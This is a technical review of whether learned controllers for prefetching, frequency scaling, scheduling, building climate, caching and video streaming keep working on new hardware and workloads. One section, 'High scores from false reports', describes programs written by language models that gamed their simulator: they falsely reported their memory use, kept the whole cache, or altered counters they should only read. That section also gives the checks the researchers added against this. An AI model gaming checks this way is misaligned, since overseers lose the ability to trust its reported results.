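AI programs supplied 17% of the traces. If the traces came only from Google and AI programs, MLOP would overtake Pythia once the AI share passed about 20%. A processor designer would want to know which programs customers will run before relying on a lead of 0.6 points.

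### The same prefetcher on different processors

Bera and colleagues also changed the simulated processor. The table shows by what percentage Pythia outperformed each rival on the 150 original traces, or on mixtures of them for several cores.

| Processor | MLOP | Bingo | SPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, one core | 3.4 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| Four cores | 5.8 | 8.2 | 6.5 |
| Twelve cores | 7.7 | 9.6 | 6.9 |
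| One core, one sixteenth of the memory bandwidth | 16.9 | 20.2 | 3.7 |
| One core, four times the memory bandwidth | 3.0 | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| One core, one eighth of the last-level cache | 3.6 | 5.1 | 2.7 |
| One core, twice the last-level cache | 3.1 | 3.4 | 4.8 |

Pythia leads in every row, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the rival. MLOP and Bingo perform poorly when bandwidth is scarce because they fetch a lot of data that programs never use. SPP fetches far less unused data, and Pythia's lead over it is slightly smaller with one sixteenth of the bandwidth than with the standard amount. Pythia's 20.2% lead over Bingo therefore reflects Bingo's wasted fetches as well as Pythia's robustness. Similarly, Rossi's controller looked superb when compared with a threshold rule that broke down under delay.

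Another experiment gives better evidence that Pythia copes with scarce bandwidth, because it compares Pythia only with a modified version of itself. Bera and colleagues made a version whose rewards ignored how busy the memory was. It performed up to 4.6% worse than the normal version when bandwidth was scarce and about the same when it was plentiful. The bandwidth reading therefore helps on processors with little bandwidth, as one would expect.

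These are mild system shifts. A distance of three cache lines means the same thing on every processor in the table, and Pythia always has the same 16 actions. The main difference is how much a wrong guess hurts performance, which Pythia's reward already takes into account.

### ZeroDVFS and the meaning of "zero-shot"

Pivezhandi and colleagues address a bigger change, moving a controller to a new board. Their controller has two learned policies, one that chooses the number of cores and the frequency and another that ranks the cores by temperature. They also trained an environment model to predict what will happen under each setting. The policies train partly on these predictions, which avoids thousands of slow runs on the real board. For a new board, they propose training the policies on predictions alone, with no measurements from that board, which they call zero-shot deployment.

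The proposal depends on how well the model predicts a board it has no data from. Pivezhandi and colleagues score it by the average of

$$\frac{|\text{predicted} - \text{actual}|}{\text{actual}}$$

The model's error was 10.9% on the TX2, where it was trained. The same model, unchanged, had an error of 64.5% on the Orin NX and 73.2% on the RubikPi, a board with a Qualcomm processor. For comparison, a model that always predicted zero would have an error of 100%.

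The model needed no training data from the new boards, so "zero-shot" describes the procedure accurately, but it is misleading about performance because the predictions were six to seven times less accurate than on the original board. The headline results, which include 7.09 times better energy efficiency, come from the TX2, so they don't show how well the policies would control the other boards. The procedure may also need some data from a new board, because one formula in the appendix converts the model's output into seconds using the longest and shortest running times on that board, which engineers would have to measure or guess.

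Recalibration with a few measurements barely helped:

| Measurements from the new board | Error on the Orin NX | Error on the RubikPi |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.5% | 73.2% |
| 10 | 60.9% | 69.2% |
| 20 | 62.3% | 67.2% |

If the new board were faster or slower only by a constant factor, ten measurements should have been enough to estimate that factor and remove most of the error. When database researchers moved running-time predictions between machines, rescaling by relative speed worked almost as well as retraining. Here, either the boards differ in a more complicated way or the adjustment method learned poorly from so few measurements.

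The appendix also gives errors of 15.8% and 22.1% after 50 measurements, but these figures need confirmation because the learning curve stops at 20 measurements and shows no sign of such a drop. If they hold, the recalibration would be impressive and quick, since a typical run takes between one and five seconds.

### Does the ranking matter more than the error?

Pivezhandi and colleagues argue that a scheduler can succeed despite large errors. It only has to pick the best setting, so the predictions can be far off as long as they put the settings in the right order. On the Orin NX, they found a Spearman rank correlation of 0.82 between predicted and actual running times and a Kendall correlation of 0.67. The Kendall figure means that the model put about five pairs in six in the right order. (The same passage gives the error on this board as 68.9%, not 64.5%, so the correlations may come from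 a different version of the test.)

The argument is sound in principle, and the correlations show that some of what the model learned remained useful. But if the calculation pooled all the programs, part of the correlation would come from distinguishing long programs from short ones, which doesn't help to choose a frequency. The controller also has to balance running time against energy, which depends on the sizes of the differences as well as their order.

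Suppose an engineer wants the lowest product of running time and energy, a common measure of efficiency. These numbers are invented:

| Board and frequency | Time (seconds) | Energy (joules) | Time × energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old board, medium | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Old board, high | 6 | 13 | 78 |
| New board, medium | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| New board, high | 9 | 13 | 117 |

On both boards, the high frequency is faster and uses more energy, so a model trained on the old board would correctly rank the two frequencies by time and by energy on the new one. It would still recommend the high frequency, which is the wrong choice on the new board because the program spends most of its time there waiting for memory. A direct test of transfer is to run the transferred policies on the new boards and compare their time and energy with those of policies trained there.

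### New programs on the old board

*ZeroDVFS* also uses "zero-shot" for programs the system has never run. A language model reads a program's source code and describes features such as its memory access pattern. A separate model predicts running time from these descriptions, simpler features of the code and, in the full version, measurements from the processor.

Pivezhandi and colleagues tested this with 42 programs and put 70% of each program's runs in the training set, so every program in the test set was also in the training set. Because they ran each program eight times at every setting, almost every test run had near-duplicates in training. This split is even easier than the leave-one-out test for query optimisers, where the training set contained variants of the test query but not the query itself.

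With this split, adding the language model's descriptions made no statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.156). The descriptions may still help with new programs, since a model that already has measurements of a program has little need for a description of it. Pivezhandi and colleagues list holding out whole programs as future work. Until someone does that, the claim about new programs is as uncertain as the one about new boards.

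### Switching between ready-made schedulers

A controller that makes fewer decisions may be easier to move to new hardware. Linux now lets users replace its process scheduler while the machine is running, and experts have written schedulers for different purposes, such as keeping games responsive. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025, *Beyond the Monolithic Scheduler*) built LAPS, which chooses among these schedulers instead of scheduling programs itself.

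LAPS repeatedly collects statistics on the processor, memory, disk and network, and turns them into 150 numbers. A small classifier uses these to identify the type of workload. LAPS then takes a vote over recent classifications, with the latest counting most, so that a brief disturbance doesn't trigger a switch. It looks up the best scheduler for the resulting workload type in a table. Wang and colleagues report an average gain of 8.91% over Linux's default scheduler.

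Wang and colleagues do all the computationally heavy learning offline, where they train the classifier, measure the overhead of switching and fill in the table. A new machine could invalidate each of these. Eight waiting tasks are a heavy load for four cores but a light one for 32, so the classifier could misclassify the workload. The best scheduler for a chip that mixes fast and slow cores may not be the best for one with identical cores, so the table could be wrong even if the classifier is right.

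The gain is therefore evidence of zero-shot transfer only for machines that supplied no data for the classifier, the switching costs or the table. For any other machine, it shows that LAPS works after calibration. A useful test would run LAPS on each new machine three times: with everything frozen, with only the table rebuilt, and with the full preparation repeated. If rebuilding the table recovered most of the lost performance, an operator could skip the more demanding steps.

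LAPS has an advantage on an unfamiliar machine because it chooses only among working schedulers written by experts. A wrong choice should slow the system somewhat but is unlikely to be disastrous. An autoscaler that sets the number of replicas directly doesn't have this protection.

### Six thousand buildings

The problem is most severe in heating and cooling systems, because no two buildings are the same. Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues (2026) say in *Building2Building* that policies trained in one building rarely work in others. They also note that most studies test a single building, and that the main existing platforms offer only a few dozen buildings in total.

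The benchmark contains 6,000 simulated buildings, 1,000 of each of six types. A house has 2 controls, a restaurant 4, a warehouse 5, a shop 9, a small office 10 and a medium office 36. The simulator is EnergyPlus, which many engineers use to model heat and energy in buildings. The policy is penalized for how far each zone's temperature is from its target and, in some tasks, for energy use.

The benchmark separates several kinds of change:

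- In goal adaptation, the building stays the same but the target temperatures or the penalty for energy change.
- In dynamics adaptation, the type of building stays the same but the climate, size and insulation change.
- In action-space transfer, the building stays the same but the set of controls changes. For example, a policy trained to set only the airflow in a small office, with 5 controls, must also set the air temperature, with 10.
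- In cross-domain generalisation, the type of building changes, and the readings and controls change with it.

Taboga and colleagues also provide a common format for buildings with different numbers of controls. It describes each building as a graph of zones and equipment, with fixed properties such as the share of each zone's walls taken up by windows. An ordinary network with ten outputs couldn't run in a building with 36 controls, but with this format a policy can apply the same small network to every zone, much as Decima applies the same networks to every stage and job.

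Taboga and colleagues divide a policy's total penalty by that of a reactive controller based on current industry guidelines, so a score below 1 means the policy did better than that controller. They also trained PPO agents on eight of the test buildings of each type, so transferred policies can be compared with agents trained on the same buildings.

Taboga and colleagues cite earlier work in which policies trained in a calibrated EnergyPlus simulation ran directly in real buildings. This result is encouraging, but calibrating the simulator means adjusting it to match measurements from the building. That counts as recalibration under the definitions used here, even if the policy never changed.

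### How many systems is that?

As with cloud clusters and servers, the sample size for a claim about new systems is the number of new systems tested, regardless of how long each test runs.

If engineers test a controller on a random sample of new systems, it may pass on every one and still fail on others. The table shows the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate across all the systems they could have sampled, given that every tested system passed.

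| New systems tested, all passed | Failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 59 | 5% |

*ZeroDVFS* used two new boards, so even complete success would have left it largely unknown whether the results hold on other hardware. Pivezhandi and colleagues also chose the boards deliberately rather than at random, which further weakens any claim about other boards.

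The effective sample size of the 6,000 buildings depends on the claim being tested. If researchers train on some small offices and hold out 200, the sample size for a claim about further small offices from the same generator is 200. For a claim about a new type of building, such as a hospital, the sample size is the number of held-out types. The benchmark has at most six types, and researchers need some of them for training. The generator also limits both claims. It varies the climate, size, windows, insulation and air leakage of a few standard designs, but leaves out other differences among real buildings, including faults and poor maintenance.

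### One policy for 25 systems

*Generalist AI Control* (Agyei and Sarhadi, 2026) trains a single neural network to control 25 systems, including underwater vehicles, aircraft, mechanical devices and chemical processes. Each system has one input and one output, such as a rudder angle and a heading. Because the systems have different numbers of state variables, Agyei and Sarhadi pad the shorter lists of variables with zeros and mark the entries the network should ignore.

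The network learned by imitating specialised controllers. Agyei and Sarhadi designed one for each system using a standard method called linear quadratic integral control, and recorded 314,630 demonstrations, an average of about 12,600 per system. In simulation, the single network performed about as well as the specialised controllers on all 25 systems. It also coped with noise, disturbances, actuator limits and target paths that were not in the training data.

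Those are new conditions on familiar systems. The network can't work out which system it is controlling, so it needs a numerical tag to identify it. Agyei and Sarhadi state that the network can't generalise to systems outside the training set. The hundreds of thousands of demonstrations therefore provide no evidence that it would work on new systems.

This is partly because the tag is an arbitrary label. The network can learn what tag 7 requires but has no basis for interpreting tag 26. The fixed properties in *Building2Building* are more promising because they have physical meaning. If a policy has trained on buildings with many different window sizes, a new building's window size gives it some information about how the building will behave. For the 25 systems, similar inputs might be mass, damping or response time.

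To add a 26th system, engineers would have to assign it a tag, collect demonstrations and retrain the network. If the demonstrations came from a specialised controller, the engineers would have to design that controller first, and could then use it instead of the network. Imitation is more useful where no good model of the system exists and the demonstrations come from a human operator. Agyei and Sarhadi suggest this use, but their 25 systems all had specialised controllers to copy.

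## Broad training, specialised policies or adaptation during use

Agyei and Sarhadi's network needs retraining for every new system. To avoid this, an operator whose traffic keeps changing has three main options: train one policy on a wide range of workloads, fit a separate policy to each workload, or let the policy keep learning while it runs. A good score means something different in each case, so each needs a different test.

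### How Genet chooses what to train on

One way to train broadly is to widen the range of training conditions until it covers whatever might happen. *GENET* (Xia, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) found that as the ranges grew, the learned policies' lead over hand-written rules shrank, even on new samples from the same ranges. The policies handled video streaming, load balancing between servers, and congestion control, which means setting how fast a computer sends data over a network. They still outperformed the rules on average, but did worse in a substantial fraction of environments.

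Xia and colleagues think the cause is that each training update uses only 20 to 50 random environments. In their widest streaming range, the maximum bandwidth ranged from 2 to 1,000 megabits per second, so consecutive batches might differ greatly and push the policy in different directions.

Their method, Genet, starts with the wide range and then concentrates on conditions where the policy clearly has something to learn. It repeats these steps:

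1. Train the policy for ten iterations on the current mix of environments.
2. Search for the settings *p* where the policy falls furthest behind a rule-based controller, as measured by

$$\text{Gap}(p) = R(\pi_{\text{rule}}, p) - R(\pi_{\text{learned}}, p)$$

3. Add those settings to the mix with a weight of 30%, and scale everything already in it down to 70% of its previous weight.

*R* is the average reward over ten environments generated with the same settings. The search tries 15 settings using Bayesian optimisation, which chooses the next one based on the results so far.

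Genet stops after nine additions. The original wide range should then make up 0.7⁹, or about 4%, of the training mix, though Xia and colleagues put it at about 10%. Performance got worse when they reserved a minimum share for the original range, even though the policy might be expected to forget the rest of that range without it.

A rule is a more useful comparison for the policy than the best possible result, because a large gap to the optimum may only mean that the environment is hard. If bandwidth changes unpredictably, no controller does well without seeing the future. But if an ordinary rule does well where the policy does badly, the policy can clearly improve. In one experiment, a streaming policy did poorly on two sets of traces. Its gap to the optimum was larger on the set with rapid fluctuations, but further training on that set barely improved its results there and worsened them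 on the other set. Training on the slower-changing set improved results on both.

Genet needs a sensible rule. When the rule was deliberately bad, the policy soon beat it everywhere, so the search found nothing useful and Genet performed about as well as ordinary training.

### Results inside and outside the training ranges

On 200 new environments from the widest ranges, Genet's policies beat conventionally trained ones by 8% to 25% in streaming, 14% to 24% in congestion control and 15% in load balancing. Some of the conventional policies had trained on narrower ranges, so the test was partly out-of-distribution for them but not for Genet's. Even so, Xia and colleagues found no clear ranking among the conventional policies trained on small, medium and wide ranges, although the wide range covered the whole test range.

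Xia and colleagues also trained policies entirely on generated bandwidths and tested them on recorded ones. Genet's policies again did better than conventional ones. The shift was only partial, because the other settings, such as queue length, still came from the training ranges.

Tests on five real network paths went further outside the training conditions. In streaming, Genet's reward was 3% to 11% higher than the better of two rule-based methods. In congestion control, it did worse than the other methods on one path. Xia and colleagues attribute this to a queue deeper than any in training. Genet's training queues held up to 200 packets, whereas the original simulator's range went up to 2,981. A wider range might have covered this path, but it would have made training harder.

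A broadly trained policy therefore needs an in-distribution test over its whole declared range, with results for each region and a count of the environments where it performs worse than the existing rule. It also needs tests just beyond each limit. Measuring how much broad training reduces performance requires a specialised policy for comparison. For example, Decima's mixed policy took 26% longer than the one trained at the test's arrival rate.

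### When breadth helps on the target itself

One would expect a specialist to win on its own workload. A study of a simulated hydroelectric plant suggests that it doesn't always.

A pumped-storage plant pumps water uphill when electricity is cheap and releases it through a turbine when electricity is expensive. *Scheduling of Variable-Speed Pumped Storage via Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kwon and Kim, 2026) divides the work between two policies. A bidding policy commits the plant to an hourly schedule a day ahead. A dispatch policy then adjusts the output every five minutes, by up to 10 megawatts, as prices move.

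Each policy needs the other for training. The dispatch policy needs schedules to train on, and the bidding policy needs to be trained on what its schedules earn, which depends on how the dispatch policy carries them out. Park and colleagues therefore trained the dispatch policy first, on seven classes of synthetic schedule. One class pumps in the cheapest hours and generates in the most expensive, another is random, and another leaves the plant idle all day. Once they had a bidding policy, they collected 2,000 of its schedules and retrained the dispatch policy on those plus the seven synthetic classes.

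Synthetic schedules were still useful at this stage, even though in use the dispatch policy will only receive schedules from the bidding policy. A dispatch policy trained only on the 2,000 collected schedules earned $260 a day less across the benchmark and $261 a day less on the bidding policy's own schedules.

The result is surprising and somewhat fragile. The prices are synthetic, and the benchmark had only 30 episodes per class. Daily revenue varies so much that a 30-day average has a standard error of about $850, although comparing both policies on the same days should reduce the noise considerably. The broad policy also won on all seven classes in which it had a decision to make. The reported p-value of 0.008 is the chance of getting seven heads in seven coin tosses. The test is one-sided and treats the seven results as independent, even though the same two policies produced all of them.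 Retraining each policy several times would be a better check.

In a separate test, the broad dispatch policy earned only $167 a day more than a controller that followed the schedule without adjustments. If the two figures are comparable, the specialist did worse than that controller.

Park and colleagues describe the synthetic schedules as a regulariser, which stops a policy from fitting the quirks of its training data. They plausibly help because schedules from a single bidding policy resemble each other. A dispatch policy trained only on those schedules has few training examples of, say, a nearly full reservoir at noon, so it is poorly prepared if its own adjustments lead there. An autoscaler trained on logs from a steady rule has the same weakness.

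Broad training is more likely to hurt performance when workloads need different actions and the policy can't tell them apart, or when the target workload makes up too little of the training. It can also hurt when the size of the reward differs between workloads. In one of the traces Hamadanian and colleagues used for request hedging, delays in busy periods were several orders of magnitude longer than in quiet ones. A single policy trained on both learned mostly from the busy periods and did poorly in the quiet ones.

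### Language models that write a heuristic for each workload

Specialisation used to mean training a neural network for each workload. Language models can now instead write a short program that engineers can read and that takes few resources to produce.

Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2025) introduced the PolicySmith system in *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!* and tried it on caches, which keep copies of data in fast storage. When a cache is full, an eviction heuristic decides what to delete. These heuristics are usually scored by miss ratio, the share of requests for data that the cache does not hold.

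The researchers specify a function that gives each cached object a priority, based on facts such as its size and how recently it was used. In each round, a language model writes 25 versions of the function. A simulator runs each version on a recorded trace, and the best two so far go into the next prompt as examples. After 20 rounds, the best of the 500 candidates becomes the heuristic for that trace. Eight such searches cost about $7 in model fees.

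All eight heuristics matched or beat 14 existing ones on the trace used in their own search. That result is a training score, and the best of 500 attempts. To interpret the result of any such search, readers need to know which workloads the search used and which ones the reported score includes. The table compares PolicySmith with two later projects, Vulcan and CacheCraft.

| Project and task | Workloads used in the search | Workloads in the reported score | Overlap |
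|---|---|---|---|
| PolicySmith, caching | One trace | The same trace | Complete |
| PolicySmith, wider caching test | One trace | Every trace in the dataset (105 or 14) | One trace |
| Vulcan, cloud scheduling | A fixed 5% of 21,600 cases | All 21,600 cases | 5% |
| Vulcan, caching | The first million requests of a trace | The full trace | The first million requests |
| Vulcan, memory placement | One program on an emulator | That program and three others on real hardware | The program but not the machine |
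| CacheCraft, language-model memory | Small samples of a benchmark, with one model | The full benchmark, with two models and two prompt lengths | Probably the sampled questions |

PolicySmith's wider test is more informative. Four heuristics, each found by searching on a single trace from a 105-trace dataset, beat every baseline on 14% to 48% of that dataset's traces. For four others, from a 14-trace Microsoft dataset, the range was 21% to 64%. The lowest of these is 3 traces out of 14, probably including the one used in the search. Beating all the baselines at once is a demanding standard, but even on average miss ratio, the best new heuristic in each dataset came second to GDSF, a hand-written rule from 1998.

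Dwivedula and colleagues conclude that their heuristics don't overfit to a single trace. That conclusion seems fair for the better ones, but less so for the one that won on only 14% of traces.

Neither test runs a specialised heuristic on later requests from the same source, which is how an operator would use it. Many of the traces last a week, so the search could have used the first few days and the test could have used the rest.

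### Vulcan and partial overlap

*VULCAN* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, for a conference in April 2027) comes closer to this. In its cloud-scheduling task, a job must finish by a deadline. It can run on cheap "spot" machines, which the cloud provider may take back at any moment, or on reliable ones at full price. The search produced one general heuristic, which saved an average of $7.12 per job compared with a simple greedy rule, 4.9 times the saving of the best hand-designed scheduler.

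The 5% overlap hardly matters, because even if the heuristic saved twice as much on the search cases as on the others, it would still save an average of $6.78 on the others. A bigger problem is that the 21,600 cases combine many job settings with spot availability records for only four types of machine. A "new" case may therefore share its record with a case from the search, much as variants of a database query share a template. Supporting a claim about next year's spot market would require later records.

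For caching, the search produced a separate heuristic for each of 32 combinations of trace, cache size and object-size setting. The new heuristics beat all nine baselines in 2 of the 32 combinations and ranked in the top three in 13. The paper's headline claim of up to two times fewer misses comes from comparisons with particular baselines. On one combination, for example, the new heuristic had a miss ratio of 35.4%, compared with 73.4% for a baseline called SIEVE.

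An operator who can score new candidates on the first million requests could also score the nine existing heuristics on them and keep the best one. Comparing Vulcan with that heuristic over the rest of the trace would be fairer than comparing it with any single fixed baseline, and would show whether writing new code works better than choosing an existing heuristic.

The memory-placement test most clearly separates performance on the workload used in the search from performance on new ones. Dwivedula and colleagues searched for a heuristic that decides which data to move from slow memory to fast memory. They ran the search with one program on an emulator, then tested the result on real hardware. The specialised gain carried over to hardware for the same program, where the heuristic was 14.2% better than the leading hand-designed system, but it didn't extend to three programs absent from the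 search, where the two were about equal.

### One rule for many workloads

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of search to look for a single rule that works widely. A language model stores data about every token in a prompt in a key-value cache, which can take up more memory than the model itself when the prompt is long. The CacheCraft project searched for a rule to decide which tokens to discard.

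The search used samples of RULER, a benchmark made up largely of retrieval tasks, with 4,096-token prompts and one Llama model. On the full benchmark, with the same model and prompt length and 88% of the cache discarded, the resulting rule scored 84.6 and the best rival scored 69.2. With a different model and prompts twice as long, the rule scored 88.6 and the best rival 74.7. The search never used this second model, so overlap with the search can't explain such a large gain on it, although the types of task were the same.

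On a different benchmark, LongBench-v2, which tests comprehension of long documents, the rule scored 0.187 and a rival scored 0.264. These averages are weak evidence, because random guessing would score 0.25 and the model scored only about 0.29 with its full cache. It is more worrying that the rule scored zero on passages of over 32,000 tokens, while the rival scored 0.176.

Poudel and colleagues tried to specialise their heuristic for the new benchmark by searching again for 500 iterations, but found nothing better than the candidate they had started with. They suspect that the search lacked the right signals, because they had chosen the available ones with retrieval in mind. The project's history supports this. The final search on RULER raised the score only from about 91.2 to 91.4, and most of the earlier progress came when the researchers redesigned what the language model could edit.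 An operator therefore can't count on an automatic search to produce a good heuristic whenever the workload changes.

### High scores from false reports

Before building Vulcan, Dwivedula and colleagues let a language model write entire eviction programs. Each program had to report to the simulator how many bytes of bookkeeping it kept per object. Some, including the best-scoring one, reported 16 bytes but used up to 40, so the simulated cache held more objects than its capacity allowed.

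How much the false claim helps depends on the size of the objects. If they are 100 bytes each, a 14,000-byte cache should hold 100, but with the false claim it holds 120. For 4,096-byte objects, the advantage is under 1%. The paper's main text and appendix give different figures for the programs' gains, so it's unclear how much of the original score was false.

A held-out trace wouldn't have exposed the problem, because the same simulator would have accepted the same false number. In CacheCraft, a candidate similarly got an artificially high score by keeping the entire cache instead of discarding most of it. Poudel and colleagues responded by checking the size of each candidate's output before scoring it.

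More capable tools didn't remove the need for checks. When Dwivedula and colleagues used a coding agent, four of its ten programs altered counters they were only supposed to read. Another contained a memory error that the tests never triggered. Vulcan now lets the language model write only a small decision function in a restricted language, while trusted code does the bookkeeping. A specialised heuristic needs a test on later data from its own workload and a measurement of its resource use that is independent of its own code.

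### Detecting a change and learning online

A collection of specialised policies is useful only if something detects when to switch between them. PolicySmith leaves this detection to other systems and suggests running the old heuristic, with degraded performance, until a new search finishes. Hamadanian and colleagues built the parts that PolicySmith leaves out for their request-hedging proxy, which duplicates requests that pass a timeout.

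The detector groups traffic by arrival rate and job size, and each group has its own policy. When a group first appears, its policy explores for a fixed period, trying both good and bad timeouts. When the group returns, the system reloads the stored policy and only fine-tunes it.

Exploration can overload the servers, so a safety monitor tracks queue lengths. If any queue passes 50 requests, a default policy takes over and turns hedging off. The learned policy regains control only when every queue has fewer than 3. The wide gap between these limits should keep control from switching back and forth. With hedging off, the queues will drain as long as the servers can handle the original requests. In a video-streaming version, the learner at first controls only the decisions where a mistake can't do much harm, and a simple rule makes the rest.

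Separate policies protect against forgetting. A single network that trains on a new workload for long enough tends to lose what it learned about the old one. When each workload lasted as long as a policy needs to learn it, separate policies did much better than a single policy, even one that received the workload's statistics as inputs. When workloads switched a thousand times faster, the single policy with those inputs did as well as the separate policies. Rapid switching mixes the workloads within each stretch of training, which effectively makes the training broad.

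Hamadanian and colleagues also tried storing old experience and training one policy on it. Several ways of choosing what to store worked for one order of workloads and failed for another. A large store left a rare new workload with too small a share of the training data, and a small one lost the experience from old workloads. Tests of an adaptive controller should therefore vary the order in which workloads arrive.

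On a lengthened version of a one-day trace with gradual changes, the full system improved tail latency by up to a factor of two, and by 22% on average, over a single policy that also kept learning and had the same safeguard. A general-purpose change detector did worse than the single policy. The full system's detector had an advantage because the researchers fitted it to the trace itself, whereas a live system could use only past traffic. This may matter little, because a 10% error rate did no harm in their controlled tests.

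### Why the transition has to count

Most of these scores cover only the period after learning has converged. They leave out exploration, when latency gets worse.

Suppose exploration makes latency worse than the default policy's by *e* for a time *T*, and the trained policy then improves on the default by *g*. Adaptation pays off only if the workload lasts for a further

$$D > \frac{eT}{g}$$

In a hypothetical case where exploration adds 40 milliseconds for 6 hours and the trained policy then saves 10 milliseconds, it takes another 24 hours of the same traffic to break even. A score taken after convergence leaves out the exploration period, so it would be a 10-millisecond gain whether the workload lasted a week or ended that afternoon. The shift adaptation score partly addresses this by penalising slow recovery, but the total over the whole trace is probably more useful to an operator.

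A test of an adaptive controller should also report how often the fallback was used and how well it would have done alone. Otherwise, a good score may be due mostly to the fallback. The fallback also needs testing under the shift. The threshold rule, for example, would have been a very poor fallback because it swung between its limits when measurements arrived ten seconds late.

The pumped-storage plant shows how much a fallback can change the result. A fixed controller takes over for the last one to six hours of each day, as needed, to return the reservoir to its target level. The learned dispatch policy earned $389 a day from its own adjustments, but reversing them cost $296. A controller that followed the schedule lost $156 a day from forced deviations and recovered $82 at the end of the day. The learned policy was therefore ahead by $167 over the full day, but would have appeared to be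 ahead by $545 if the end-of-day trades had been left out.

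## What field trials show

Most results so far come from simulators or replayed traces. Unlike these, a live service exposes the controller to the real mix of workloads, including rare ones that nobody recorded, and to changes that continue for months after training ends. It also responds to the controller's choices, which affect download speeds and may make viewers leave if the video stalls too often. Live results are noisier, though, because two controllers never face exactly the same conditions.

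### How the Puffer trial works

Puffer, the source of the logs that showed the problem with replayed download speeds, is a free website that streams live US television. Stanford researchers began a randomised trial of video-quality controllers on it in January 2019. The server cuts each channel into two-second chunks and encodes every chunk in ten versions, from about 200 to 5,500 kilobits per second. The controller chooses which version of each chunk to send. The viewer's player buffers up to 15 seconds of video, and the picture freezes if the buffer runs out before the next chunk arrives. Larger versions usually look better but make a freeze more likely.

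Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2020), in *Learning in situ*, assigned each viewing session at random to one of five controllers and didn't tell viewers which one they had. The controllers were:

- BBA, a buffer-based rule. The more video the buffer holds, the larger the chunk it allows.
- MPC-HM, which predicts download speed from the last five chunks and plans several chunks ahead.
- RobustMPC-HM, a more cautious version of MPC-HM.
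- Pensieve, a neural network that chooses the version directly. It learned by reinforcement learning in a simulator.
- Fugu, which plans as MPC-HM does but uses a neural network to predict how long each possible chunk would take to arrive. The network trained on real Puffer downloads, and Yan and colleagues retrained it every day on the previous two weeks of data.

Fugu and the two MPC controllers all try to maximise the same score. For each chunk it is

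$$Q_i - |Q_i - Q_{i-1}| - 100 \times \max(T_i - B_i,\, 0)$$

where *Q* is picture quality in decibels, *T* is the time the chunk takes to arrive and *B* is the number of seconds of video in the buffer. The last term is the penalty for stalling.

Fugu predicts a probability for each range of arrival times instead of a single time. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose the buffer holds 3 seconds, and a large chunk has a 90% chance of arriving in 1.5 seconds and a 10% chance of taking 5. The most likely outcome is no stall, but the expected stall is 0.2 seconds, which lowers the score by 20 points, probably far more than the better picture would add. When Yan and colleagues tried a version of Fugu that used only a single predicted time, it spent five times as much time stalled.

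### What the trial found

The main trial ran from January to October 2019, with a break in August, and covered 13.1 years of video in 637,189 streams. The trial measured picture quality by structural similarity (SSIM), which compares the compressed picture with the original.

| Controller | Time stalled | Picture quality (dB) | Variation in quality (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu | 0.13% | 16.64 | 0.74 |
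| MPC-HM | 0.22% | 16.61 | 0.79 |
| BBA | 0.19% | 16.56 | 1.11 |
| Pensieve | 0.17% | 16.26 | 1.05 |
| RobustMPC-HM | 0.12% | 16.01 | 0.98 |

Fugu was the only controller that consistently beat BBA, a simple buffer rule, on both stalls and picture quality. RobustMPC-HM stalled about as little as Fugu but had the worst picture quality. Pensieve stalled slightly less than BBA, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and its picture quality was 0.30 decibels worse.

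Only 4% of streams stalled, and connections slower than 6 megabits per second accounted for 14% of viewing time but 83% of stalls. A controller could therefore perform very well on typical connections and still do worse than its competitors in the trial because of how it handled slow ones.

People assigned to Fugu also watched for 5% to 9% longer on average. In the preprint of *Learning in situ*, Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2019) had reported an increase of 10% to 20%, based on 8.5 years of video. They then collected more data and corrected errors in their analysis software. The remaining difference comes entirely from people who watched for more than three hours, and the researchers say they don't fully understand it.

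### The same design trained in emulation

Fugu's success could come from its design or from its training data. To separate the two, Yan and colleagues built an emulator that ran the real server and real browsers over an artificial connection. The connection had a fixed delay of 40 milliseconds, and its download speed followed US government measurements of home broadband. They trained a second copy of Fugu in the emulator and added it to the live trial for about two months.

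The emulator-trained copy did far worse than the original, and worse than every other controller in the trial. This is close to a comparison with a matched reference, because the two copies shared a design and served viewers drawn at random from the same audience. The result doesn't show which part of the emulator caused the gap, because the recorded speeds differed from Puffer's, which is a workload shift, and the fixed delay also made the emulator a simpler system than the real internet.

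Emulator results also poorly predicted the live performance of the other controllers. In emulation, Pensieve stalled least and MPC-HM had the best picture quality, so each seemed a reasonable choice, depending on the operator's priorities. In live use, Fugu had better picture quality than both and stalled less.

### Why Pensieve did badly

Pensieve had beaten BBA and both MPC controllers in its developers' own tests, some of which ran on real networks. Yan and colleagues offer several explanations for the different result on Puffer.

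One possible explanation for Pensieve's poor performance on Puffer is a mismatch between networks. Pensieve trained partly on the same government measurements as the emulator, and the speeds in those measurements differ markedly from Puffer's. Yan and colleagues tested this explanation by training a new Pensieve on speeds recorded on Puffer and running it alongside the old one for a month. The new version did better than the old one but still significantly worse than BBA and Fugu, so the mismatch in speeds explains only part of the problem. Recorded speeds also leave out things such as varying delay and the effect of chunk size on speed, so even the retrained Pensieve learned under simplified network conditions.

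Another explanation is that Pensieve maximises bitrate, the amount of data per second of video, whereas the trial measured SSIM. Pensieve had the second-highest bitrate, after BBA. The other four controllers also received the SSIM of every version of the upcoming chunks, but Pensieve did not. Yan and colleagues couldn't modify Pensieve to use SSIM, so the trial doesn't show how well such a version would have done.

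Pensieve's developers had also tested it mostly on a single video, and had tested the multi-video version that Puffer needed much less. Yan and colleagues asked the developers for advice, trained six models and picked the best after trying them on a few real networks, so carelessness is unlikely to be the cause. Facebook's experience with a similar controller supports this explanation. Yan and colleagues report that in a live test there of 30 million streams, the controller raised bitrate by 1.6% and made no detectable difference to stalling.

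In *Practically High Performant Neural Adaptive Video Streaming*, Patel, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a controller called Gelato by reinforcement learning in a simulator, as with Pensieve. Unlike Pensieve, Gelato maximises SSIM, receives the size and SSIM of upcoming chunks, and was trained on Puffer traces, from April and May 2021. When it ran on Puffer from October 2022 to October 2023, it stalled 78% less than a version of Fugu that had not been retrained since February 2019, with a picture 0.12 decibels better, and 81% less than BBA, with a picture 0.15 decibels better.

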